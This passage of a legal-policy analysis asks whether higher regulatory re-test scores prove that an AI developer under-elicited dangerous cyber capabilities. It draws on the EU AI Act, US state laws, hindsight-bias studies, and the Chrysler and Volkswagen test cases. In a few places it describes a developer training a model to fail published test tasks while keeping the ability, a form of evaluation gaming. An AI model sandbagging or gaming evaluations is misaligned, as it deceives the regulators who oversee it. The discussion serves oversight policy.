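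The Code matters more in practice for companies that have signed it, because the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list. In a case against Meta, the Commission would have to argue from Article 55 itself, but it could still cite the Code to show what methods developers knew about.

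Following the Code does not guarantee safety from enforcement either. The Code's first objective states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, and the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies draw up at the Commission's request. *Regulating AI Agents* overstates the Code's effect when it describes compliance with the Code as creating that presumption. A developer could follow Appendix 3 closely and still face an accusation based on a re-test, though the Commission would find it awkward to punish a company for using methods it had approved as adequate.

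### The need to prove fault

Even if the higher score proves a breach, the European Commission can fine the provider only if it also shows intent or negligence, as Article 101 requires. The Commission can still act under Article 93 without proving fault, by requesting measures that bring the provider into compliance or reduce a risk.

The Act does not define negligence. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities may fine a company that could not have been unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct, whether or not it knew it was breaking the GDPR. If the court applied the same standard to AI developers, the question would be what the developer in the example knew, or could not have missed, when it chose its settings.

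The regulator's higher score is poor evidence of a breach because it came after the developer's test. Better evidence would be transcripts in which the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens, or a message from an engineer who asked for a larger token budget and did not get one. Published research, such as AISI's results on larger budgets, would also count if it had appeared before the developer ran its test.

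The date of the test also matters because the Commission promised that, in the first year from 2 August 2025, it would treat signatories that did not fully implement the Code immediately after signing as acting in good faith, and would not reproach them for violating the Act. If the developer in the example had signed and tested its model in February 2026, it would have a strong defence against a fine for that test, even if the AI Office ran the re-test in October, after enforcement began.

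Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the developer made under the Code. Article 101 does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. Signing the Code could count as cooperation, but a signatory that ignored Appendix 3 also broke a commitment. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so judges may examine for themselves whether the higher score supports the finding of infringement.

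### State laws in the United States

The strict view has much less support in US state law. California's transparency act, SB 53, requires the largest developers to follow the catastrophic risk frameworks they publish, but it does not require tests to reflect the state of the art. It also prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about those risks and about whether a developer follows its framework.

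In California, then, a re-test matters if it helps to show that a developer broke a promise or made a false statement. Suppose the developer in the example had promised in its framework to test an unguarded version with at least 50 million tokens per attempt. Its own records would show that it broke the promise, and the re-test would show only that the breach affected the score. If the developer had promised only a cyber test before release, it kept the promise by making a single attempt at each task, and the 54% would not change that. The law therefore gives developers a reason to describe their tests vaguely, although they must explain how they assess dangerous capabilities.

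Whether a developer's statement is false depends on its exact wording. A higher score on a re-test disproves "The model cannot solve more than 20% of the tasks" but not "The model solved 20% of the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens." California makes an exception, however, for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The attorney general would have to determine what the developer knew about the limits of its test when it reported the result, which is much the same question the Commission faces under Article 101.

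New York's RAISE Act follows the California model, so a high score from a re-test would play a similar role there. Neither state would need the score to prove its case if the developer's records contradicted what it had published.

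## The view that a higher score shows only more effort

The opposite view is that the 54% in the example shows only that the evaluator tried harder. A developer stops testing when its time or budget runs out, usually without knowing how much more the model could do. Anyone who later tests the model with more time, more money or newer methods can usually get a higher score. If a higher score proved fault, almost every developer would be at fault, including those that had tested carefully.

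### How much later techniques can add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds. It measures each technique by its "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training computation would have to increase for the model to perform as well without the technique. Most had a gain above 5, and some above 20.

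In one case, researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each maths problem and trained a second model to pick the best. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat one with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much computation to train. The extra training took about 0.05% as much computation as the original training. Another team later improved how the second model learns to judge solutions, for a further gain of about 8. A developer that tested with the first method when it was the best available would have reported a score that a later tester could beat.

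Sometimes more attempts were enough to produce a higher score. A small coding model that generated a million candidate solutions per problem outperformed a model 30 times its size that generated a thousand.

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published results, and researchers who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does best. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that combining techniques brings diminishing returns, and they left open whether the total improvement has a ceiling. The study therefore supports the claim that later testers usually do better, but not that they always will.

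The models in the study are now old, and newer ones can often score higher just by working longer on a task, as AISI found in *More compute, more capability*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, makes the same point about models that reason step by step. This weakens the developer's defence somewhat, because a later tester in 2026 may get a higher score by using more compute on a technique the developer already had. In 2023, the higher score often came from a technique the developer could not have known about.

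### The later tester's advantages

The developer in the example could not have used the evaluator's newer scaffold, but it could have expected a better one to appear. Davidson and colleagues advised developers to treat every score as a lower bound and to add protection before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which they cite, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. The developer could not have applied this rule with only one attempt per task, because a model that solves a task 10% of the time will fail a single attempt nine times out of ten.

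In a policy quoted in the 2025 review, one developer promises to account for the tools and scaffolds an attacker might use, and for possible further improvements from automated AI research. A developer that makes such a promise has foreseen that scores will rise after release. It is then fair to judge the developer on whether it left a reasonable margin for that rise, rather than on whether it guessed the technique.

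If the later technique involves further training, the developer can also object that the evaluator may have taught the model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at things it could already do from training that extends what it can do. A higher score after training does not by itself show which happened. The difference matters for the accusation of under-elicitation, because a developer cannot have missed a capability that the model did not yet have. It may not matter much to the public if criminals can train the model the same way.

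A later tester can also learn from the public. Suppose users discovered in the third month after release that the model solves more cyber tasks if it first writes a plan to a file. The evaluator could copy the trick in an afternoon, but the developer had no users to learn from before release. After release, the developer often knows more than the evaluator because it can monitor how customers use the model through its API. Public discoveries are therefore a better excuse for a low score before release than for failing to update the assessment afterwards.

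The evaluator may also know which abilities to test. A developer has to divide its staff and computation among biology, cyberattacks, manipulation and other risks, while an evaluator that has read reports of the model breaking into web servers can devote all its testing to that ability. This would be a good defence for a developer that had missed an obscure ability, but the developer in the example tested the model on the same 50 cyber tasks as the evaluator.

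These advantages do not explain why the developer made single attempts, set a low token cap and did not test the unguarded version. One long run on each of the 50 tasks would have cost about $500 at AISI's average cost. Davidson and colleagues had recommended using the best available enhancements in dangerous capability tests more than two years earlier. AISI's checklist for elicitation includes trying well-known prompting methods and fixing "egregious failures", such as those a broken tool might cause. AISI also calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says that methods often transfer poorly between models. This helps to excuse a developer for missing a prompt, but not for making only one attempt.

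### Hindsight bias

Even an authority that tries to judge the developer by what the developer knew at release may find this hard because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the description, while others read a version that ended by reporting one of the outcomes as true, whether or not it was. Among English-speaking students, those who read no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, the reported outcome seemed more likely to the students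 who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed how students who did not know it had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. The third task resembles a regulator's, because a regulator has to reconstruct what a developer could have expected.

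Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 out of 7 if they read no outcome, and at 5.78 if they read that the British had won. An official who knows about the 54% could likewise overrate the importance of a line in the developer's log that records an attempt ending at the token limit. The line may look like an obvious warning now, but it was one of hundreds of routine entries at the time.

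FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. One failure, the 2025 preprint *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and only a small one (0.12) when they pooled all comparisons. The other, a 2024 work on the same subject, reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may rest on the same data. The case for hindsight bias does not depend on this one design, and later studies tested it on legal judgments.

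Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students to judge a precaution against a flood. A city had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to employ an operator in winter to raise it if ice or debris blocked the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million in damage, so the precaution was worth its cost if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. The others heard practically the same evidence at a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge warned some of them about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently.

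| Group | Thought the city should employ, or should have employed, an operator |
|---|---|
| Before a flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After a flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| After a flood, with the judge's warning | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most participants who knew about the flood found the city negligent for a choice that three quarters of the first group would have made. The warning made no measurable difference. The participants were students who decided alone, without discussing the case as a jury would, and a trial may invite blame in a way that a planning hearing does not. But judges show the bias too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan with 84 German judges, in which those who knew about the harm found it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. *Inside the Judicial Mind* reports a significant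 effect among 167 US federal magistrate judges.

### Judging the developer's test without the higher score

Officials at the AI Office who know that a model scored 54% will probably overestimate how easily the developer could have predicted that score. Telling them to ignore the result is unlikely to be enough. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think it is more effective to have people work out how the same facts could have led to a different outcome. An official could use the evidence available at release to list reasons for thinking that a larger budget would have made no difference. If the transcripts show that the model stopped without a solution long before the limit, the list might be quite persuasive.

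Oeberst and Goeckenjan also suggest giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had at the time. The AI Office could give an expert the developer's records and the research published before release, and ask whether the test was adequate without revealing the re-test's result. Oeberst and Goeckenjan note that a blind review is impossible in a highly publicised case, so the office should commission it before the re-test if it can. The review would also catch a developer that tested poorly but was lucky in the re-test's result. The developer's single attempts would have been just as poor a test if the evaluator had scored 21% instead of 54%, but few people would have complained.

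The higher score still has some value as evidence even when there is a blind review. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that bad decisions tend to produce worse outcomes than good ones, so courts are often too quick to disregard outcomes. An outcome is relevant to the extent that it is more likely on one side's account than on the other's.

Suppose, with invented figures, that re-tests find a gap as large as the one in the example for 90% of careless developers and 30% of careful ones. Finding such a gap then triples the odds that a developer was careless. If one developer in five is careless, the probability rises from 20% to about 43%, which justifies an investigation but not a fine. If the gap showed only more effort, it would appear equally often among careful and careless developers, and the probability would stay at 20%. The gap would be much stronger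 evidence of carelessness if the evaluator had used only tools and budgets that were ordinary at release, because re-tests of careful developers' models would then seldom find one.

The essay also discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, a US case in which a police officer shot an unarmed driver who, the officer said, had seemed to reach for a weapon. Most of the judges held that the absence of a weapon was irrelevant because the officer could not have known about it. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide whether the driver had really moved as the officer described. The case is closer to a re-test than the flood is, because the driver was already unarmed when the officer fired, just as an unchanged model already had its abilities when the developer tested it. A re-test could likewise help check the developer's account. If the developer says its transcripts showed no sign of a workable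 attack on the network, and the model succeeds on a second attempt at the same settings, the account becomes harder to believe.

### The effect on what developers publish

Punishing developers for higher scores on re-tests could also make them more secretive. A developer that publishes a score of 20%, a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a threshold of 40% gives outsiders exact numbers to beat. The developer would be safer writing that the model has "limited" cyber abilities and setting the threshold at "significant" help to attackers. Developers might also stop giving AISI and CAISI voluntary access if the results could lead to an EU fine. Regulators would then have less information for judging the next model.

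Little direct evidence shows that developers would react this way. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry response to a draft of the Code of Practice, comes fairly close to such evidence. It warns that others may misread figures such as the computation used to run a model, because there is no standard method for reporting them, and it opposes "non-restrictive" access for external evaluators. But it objects to the duties themselves and does not claim that penalties would lead developers to publish less.

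Research on auditors suggests that penalties could also lead to more testing. Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, show with a mathematical model that auditors who expect biased judges will probably put in more effort than is efficient. Kamin and Rachlinski predicted the same for anyone who might face a negligence claim. Excessive testing wastes money, but too little may be the worse mistake for a model that could help with serious attacks. Developers could also test more but publish less. In the EU, signatories of the Code must describe their elicitation to the AI Office whether or not they publish it, so publishing less would mainly hurt outside researchers and the public.

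Developers would have less incentive to be vague if regulators punished poor methods rather than low scores. A developer that had repeated its tests, allowed generous budgets and tested the unguarded version could publish its settings without much fear, even if someone later got a higher score. A developer with poor methods would still want to hide them, as it would under any rule that punishes bad testing.

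## The view that only a test fixed in advance can prove a breach

On this view, the law or a standards body should publish a protocol that prescribes the tasks, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and scoring. The developer runs the test before release, and the regulator repeats it later on the same version of the model. The developer could then hardly complain about hindsight, because it knew before release which test the regulator would run. The 54% in the hypothetical example would not prove a breach on this view, because the evaluator chose the settings after the developer had finished testing.

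The developer in the example could still be found in breach. Suppose a protocol had required it to test the unguarded version with three attempts per task and 10 million tokens per attempt, and to add protection at a score of 40%. Making single attempts at 2.5 million tokens would have broken the protocol whatever the model scored, and the developer's own records would prove the breach. If the developer had followed the protocol and reported 20%, and the regulator then got 44% under the same protocol, the two could no longer argue about budgets or scaffolds. The developer would have to show that chance explained the gap, or admit that it had run the test wrongly or misreported the result.

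### What a protocol would have to specify

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. This guidance lists many of the settings that affect a score and the choices that outside evaluators should record and justify. It leaves out tests of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, so it does not fully cover the cyber test in the example. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol for agents in 2024. A protocol that could prove a breach would have to settle at least the following.

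| Item | What the protocol would fix |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, whether its safeguards are on, and who hosts it, since hosts may run the same model in compressed form or with less working memory |
| Tasks | The task set and its version number, with separate tasks for practice and for the final score |
| Scaffold and tools | The software version, the available tools and any internet access |
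| Prompts | The instructions to the model, and how far a tester may adapt them |
| Effort | The token budget and time limit per attempt, and the reasoning setting, which controls how much text the model produces before it answers |
| Attempts | The number per task, and whether one success is enough or the average counts |
| Scoring | The correct answer to each task, or a marking guide and a named grader |
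| Faults and cheating | Which failures the tester repairs, and what happens if the model finds the answer in a leftover file |
| Result | The allowance for chance, and the score that triggers further duties |
| Records | The logs and settings that both sides must keep |

Prompts are among the hardest things to fix in advance. The International Network thinks testers who compare models should always score them in the same way, but it is more flexible about how they get the answers. A prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about what that model can do. If a protocol required the same prompt for every model, the scores would be easy to compare but some would be too low. METR's protocol instead fixes the procedure. The tester improves the prompts and scaffold on practice tasks, then runs the final tasks with a set budget and number of runs. Two honest testers could follow this procedure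 and still get different scores because one was better at the practice stage.

Separate practice tasks also use up much of the task set. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though the tuning share can be smaller if the set is very large. In the 50-task example, that would leave 10 to 15 tasks for the final score, each counting for about 7 to 10 percentage points. The standards body would have to write 200 tasks to keep 50 for the final score at a 25% share.

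The protocol also needs a rule for failures that come from the test rather than the model. In guidelines published alongside its protocol, METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures, which a tester may repair even during the final test, from "real" ones. The tester should try in good faith to overcome real failures on the practice tasks, but must count any that remain in the final test. METR lets the tester choose how to treat failures that fall between the two. That is sensible for research, but if two testers chose differently in a legal dispute, they would be arguing about settings again.

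A precise pass mark does not help much if other parts of the test are vague. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, sets one threshold at solving cyber tasks that take a median human expert eight hours, with 50% reliability. The threshold applies to an "elicited" model, so a developer and a regulator who agree on both figures could still reach opposite results if they use different token budgets.

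### The Chrysler case

Even a detailed protocol can omit the one setting the result depends on. This happened in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998), in which the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, stopped the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) from forcing a recall.

NHTSA requires seat belt anchorages, the points that hold the belts to the car, to withstand a pull that rises to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds and stays there for ten more. The tester applies the force through an L-shaped metal block that represents a human pelvis. The standard did not specify where on the seat to place the block.

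Chrysler tested the design of its 1995 Cirrus and Dodge Stratus cars with the block against the seat back, and later certified that the cars complied. In July 1995, NHTSA hired a laboratory to check a Cirrus. The laboratory put the block further forward to keep the buckles and webbing from breaking, and one anchorage failed after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds. Chrysler repeated the test that way and got similar results, so it did not dispute the reading. Instead, it argued in a December 1995 memorandum, which NHTSA has published, that it had used a permitted procedure and passed. It refused to recall about 91,000 cars.

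NHTSA acknowledged that neither the standard nor its laboratory instructions specified where to place the block. It relied on a general notice from 1991 presuming that a car must pass at every setting a standard leaves open. The trial court found that Chrysler had taken reasonable care and had not received sufficient notice, but ordered the recall anyway.

The D.C. Circuit reversed that order. It found that a company acting in good faith could not have identified with "ascertainable certainty" what the agency expected. The 1991 notice did not mention the block. To find the range of positions that NHTSA now demanded, Chrysler would have had to consult a different safety standard and then guess that only one of its dimensions applied. NHTSA's own diagram showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had run the test that way itself. NHTSA also argued that a recall, unlike a fine, did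 not require fair notice. The judges disagreed because a recall is also expensive for a company.

NHTSA later amended the standard to clarify the position of the test device, citing an earlier court ruling that its procedures gave manufacturers too little notice.

If an AI law prescribed the 50 tasks in the example but no token budget, a regulator that accused the developer based on runs at 50 million tokens would be in much the same position as NHTSA. Its case would be weaker still if it had published its own results at 2.5 million tokens. The American ruling does not bind European courts, but EU law's principle of legal certainty requires rules that carry penalties to be clear enough for companies to know their duties.

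The Chrysler case gives only limited support to the view that a breach requires a test fixed in advance. NHTSA accused the company of failing a specific test and never claimed that the cars were unsafe. It could have sought a recall for a safety defect, which is a separate ground in US law, and the judges limited their ruling to cases without such a defect. Article 55 of the AI Act also differs from the seat belt standard because it refers to the state of the art, which gives developers notice that they have to keep up with research. Laws often punish a lack of reasonable care without listing every precaution. The case is good authority against treating a failed test as a breach when the regulator never fixed the decisive setting, but it does not rule out proving careless testing from the developer's records.

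### The Volkswagen case

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a company can pass a fixed test and defeat its purpose. In the laboratory, the cars met US limits for nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Software in the cars detected official tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. The software may have affected roughly 482,000 cars sold in the United States, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*.

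Volkswagen's violation was the software that the road readings helped uncover, not the readings themselves. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* traces the first doubts to 2014, when a West Virginia University team and the International Council on Clean Transportation measured increased emissions from the cars in use. EPA and California's air regulator then found the software, and EPA's notice to Volkswagen in September 2015 concerned a "defeat device", which the Clean Air Act prohibits. The act also requires manufacturers to certify that their cars will meet federal standards, and every car on sale needs an EPA certificate, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. A car without such software could pollute more on a steep road than in the laboratory without breaking the law for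 that reason alone.

A re-test outside the protocol could serve the same purpose as the road measurements. A much higher score would give the regulator a reason to look for a cause. If the regulator found that the developer had trained the model to fail the prescribed tasks, that training would be the breach, and the regulator would not have to prove that its own settings were fair.

The EU went further and made a road test part of the approval of new cars. It had started work on this before the scandal. Since September 2017, newly approved models have had to complete a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads carrying portable measuring equipment. Their emissions may exceed the laboratory limit, which for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre, by a tolerance called the conformity factor.

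| Newly approved models from | Conformity factor | Diesel limit on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The original factor gave manufacturers time to adapt, while the later ones allow only for the portable equipment's measurement error. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the tolerance, and in 2018 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had no power to loosen a limit set by Parliament and the Council. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities were not entitled to sue, so it did not decide whether the tolerance was lawful.

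An AI law could also combine a prescribed test with a less predictable one. The road test fixes the mix of town, country and motorway driving and the range of temperatures, but not the exact route. An AI evaluator could likewise use unseen tasks, any publicly available scaffold and a token budget within a published range. A factor of 1.43 would raise the example's 40% threshold to 57% in such a re-test, so the developer would pass with 54%. A factor of 1.1 would raise the threshold only to 44%, and the developer would fail.

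Multiplying a limit by a fixed factor works better for exhaust gases than for test scores, which cannot exceed 100%. An 80% threshold multiplied by 1.43 would be 114%, which no model could exceed. A margin in percentage points would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to choose its size. Engineers can measure the error of exhaust equipment by comparing it with laboratory instruments, but it is much harder to say how much the scores of two careful AI testers should differ.

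### Keeping a fixed test useful

A protocol written in early 2025 might well have set a budget of a few million tokens, and AISI's later findings on larger budgets would have made it obsolete within about a year. Standards bodies work more slowly than that. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write standards for the AI Act, adopted an "exceptional package" of measures to speed up their work, but their target was still the last quarter of 2026. Test tasks also become outdated, because once the best models solve nearly all of them, the scores no longer show which model is more capable.

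Dated versions of the test protocol would help. The International Network recommends numbering versions of test software so that testers can trace every score to the version that produced it. A law would also have to state which version of the protocol applies. For a fine over pre-release testing, the fair choice is the version in force when the developer ran the test. A developer that updates its risk assessment after release could reasonably be required to use the current version. The standards body could revise the token budget every six months without reopening the rest of the protocol.

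Developers could also train for a published test. A model that has seen the answers to an ordinary benchmark in training may score too high. A developer that wants a low score on dangerous tasks could instead train the model to refuse or fail anything that resembles the published tasks, while leaving the underlying ability largely intact. Secret tasks make this harder. After the Volkswagen discovery, EPA told manufacturers that it would supplement its usual checks with evaluations designed to look for defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

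In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a small public programme, AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) describes as a neutral place to test models that developers volunteer. Outsiders contribute data that nobody else can see, and NIST runs every model on it with the same measures and publishes the results. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, not cyberattacks or weapons. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new tasks while the collection is so small.

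The test tasks are hard to keep secret if the developer and the regulator must run the same test, because a developer that receives the tasks before release can train on them. The standards body could write two sets of equal difficulty and keep one for the regulator, but the scores would then differ partly because the tasks differ. The standards body would also have to prevent the developer from copying the secret set while the regulator uses it on the developer's computers. The Commission's power to have logging switched off would help prevent this.

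Attackers can ignore the protocol's token budget, so if a developer may stop at that limit, the official score could be far below what an attacker with a few thousand dollars could get from the model. The law could treat the protocol as a minimum and require the developer to continue if the transcripts show the model still making progress when it runs out of tokens. A regulator could prove from the records that a developer had not reached the minimum. Whether a developer had gone far enough beyond it would remain a matter of judgement, so this approach loses some of the certainty that makes a fixed test attractive. It still seems better, because a developer judged only on the official test has little reason to look for dangers outside it.

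### Standards and guidance in 2026

Most existing guidance describes how to choose settings and leaves the choice to the tester. For example, AISI's Science of Evaluations team developed an elicitation checklist over two months to make the institute's own experiments easier to reproduce and compare. According to AISI, the checklist includes establishing a baseline, deciding what type of analysis to do, running a pilot study and keeping test data out of the development data. Researchers must also report techniques that did not work, so that colleagues do not repeat them. AISI treats the more creative parts of elicitation as "evolving norms". A regulator could use such a checklist to judge whether a developer worked methodically, but two testers could follow every item with token budgets that differed twentyfold.

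Common software would remove some of the differences between testers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing toolkit, Inspect, to the public in 2024 and has since added a guide to its methods, introduced in *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. A protocol could specify the version and settings of such a toolkit, which both sides could download.

The chapter on evaluations in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets no protocol for the EU's re-tests and leaves the tasks, budgets and scoring to the European Commission and the experts it appoints. Nothing in the chapter would prevent the Commission from publishing these settings in advance, which would answer much of the objection about notice without waiting for a standards body.

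In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. In response, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to address evaluations for certification, because test results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented another draft, which moves away from a uniform test and helps organisations build assessments around their own needs.

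International standards for testing AI are at an early stage. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published a specification that applies existing software-testing standards to AI and bases the choice of test methods on a system's risks. In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard specifically for testing generative AI that covers benchmarks and adversarial testing (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). ISO lists it as an approved project with a draft prepared by a working group. The draft covers systems that take and return text, so it may not suit an agent that runs commands on a practice network.

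A European standard would carry the most legal weight, because under the AI Act only harmonised standards create a presumption that a developer complies. CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard for the Act on 12 July 2026, but it covers quality management (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). The European Commission may also request standards for the duties of general-purpose model providers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The Code of Practice is meant to fill the gap until such standards exist (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). Once the standards bodies finish a text, the Commission must review it before publishing the reference in the EU's Official Journal. Developers would probably release several generations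 of models before a prescribed test got through all these stages.

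## The view that re-tests should lead to correction, not punishment

Supporters of this view hold that a re-test is good evidence of what a model can do now but weak evidence of what its developer did wrong earlier. They think a high score should lead to stronger safeguards or limits on the model's availability, without anyone having to decide whether the developer was at fault. The regulator could act before a standards body prescribes a test, because it would not be accusing the developer of failing a prescribed test.

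In the hypothetical example, a reliable result of 54% is above the developer's own threshold, which is reason enough to add protection, whoever was to blame for the earlier 20%. Most explanations that could excuse the developer do not make the model any less dangerous.

| Explanation for the higher score | Does it help the developer against a fine? | Does it remove the need for protection? |
|---|---|---|
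| An update made the model more capable | Yes, if the accusation concerns the test before release | No, if the update is on the market |
| The evaluator had a newer scaffold | Usually | No, once attackers can get a similar one |
| The evaluator allowed more tokens and attempts | Partly | No, if attackers can afford them |
| The evaluator was lucky | Yes | Yes, if a repeat brings the score back down |
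| The evaluator used an unguarded version | It depends on what the developer claimed to have tested | Possibly, if the released model's safeguards work |

The authority can rule out luck by repeating the test. Its use of an unguarded version is a bigger problem, because the public cannot get the 54% result from the released model if its filters reliably block attacks. The evaluator would also have to test the released version before asking for more protection.

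### Measures under Article 93

The EU's AI Act already allows some correction without fault. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, or to mitigate risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The article does not require intent or negligence for any of these requests.

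The wording requires a "serious and substantiated concern" only for mitigation, although a recall is far more drastic. Read literally, the Commission would need its own evaluation to ask for a new filter, but could ask for a recall because of a score that AISI had published. A developer would answer that a recall cannot be "necessary and appropriate" on evidence too weak to justify a filter. That seems the better reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who in September described restriction, withdrawal and recall as options for "extreme cases".

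Article 93 also lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. The Commission therefore has no obvious way to ask a developer simply to repeat a poor test. It could ask for a new test as part of mitigation, since a developer cannot choose adequate safeguards without knowing what its model can do, but the developer might object that a test measures a risk without reducing it.

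Article 93 does not require the Commission to show that a developer breached a duty. A developer might still argue for that requirement, even if the Commission need not show fault, by citing a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces this recital, which lists mitigation, restriction, withdrawal and recall among the ways to enforce providers' obligations. But a recital cannot add a condition that Article 93 lacks. The recital does give providers procedural rights from general EU product law, including a statement of reasons and, except in urgent cases, a chance to respond.

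The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. If the same meanings apply, withdrawing a model means no longer offering it, and recalling it means also cutting off existing customers. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can do both within hours. A developer that has published the weights can take down the download page but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded, so a re-test may come too late for a full correction.

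*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI agents, compares Article 93 with the Act's rules for AI systems. If the operator of a system does not correct a problem in time, the national authority must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Under Article 93, the Commission can only "request" that the provider of a model take such steps, but a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine. The provider would then be fined for failing to correct the problem, whatever caused its low score.

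### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take mitigation measures, the Commission may make these commitments binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". In the example, the developer could offer to add a filter against cyberattacks and to allow very long runs only for customers whose identity it has checked. This would protect the public without a long dispute over the 20%.

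It is unclear whether such a decision would also protect the developer from a fine for its earlier testing. The phrase "no further grounds for action" suggests that it would. But under Article 101 the European Commission must consider these commitments when it sets a fine, so they evidently do not always rule one out. A cautious developer would ask for a decision that expressly covers its past testing.

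Under Article 6 of its implementing regulation, the European Commission may reopen closed proceedings for a fine if the developer breaks its commitments, the measures do not work or the model's systemic risks change significantly. It may also reopen them if it closed the case on incomplete or misleading information, so a developer that had concealed the logs of a poor test could not rely on the closure.

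The AI Office already uses informal talks in other areas. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent copyright requests in August to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal compliance dialogues.

### Interim measures

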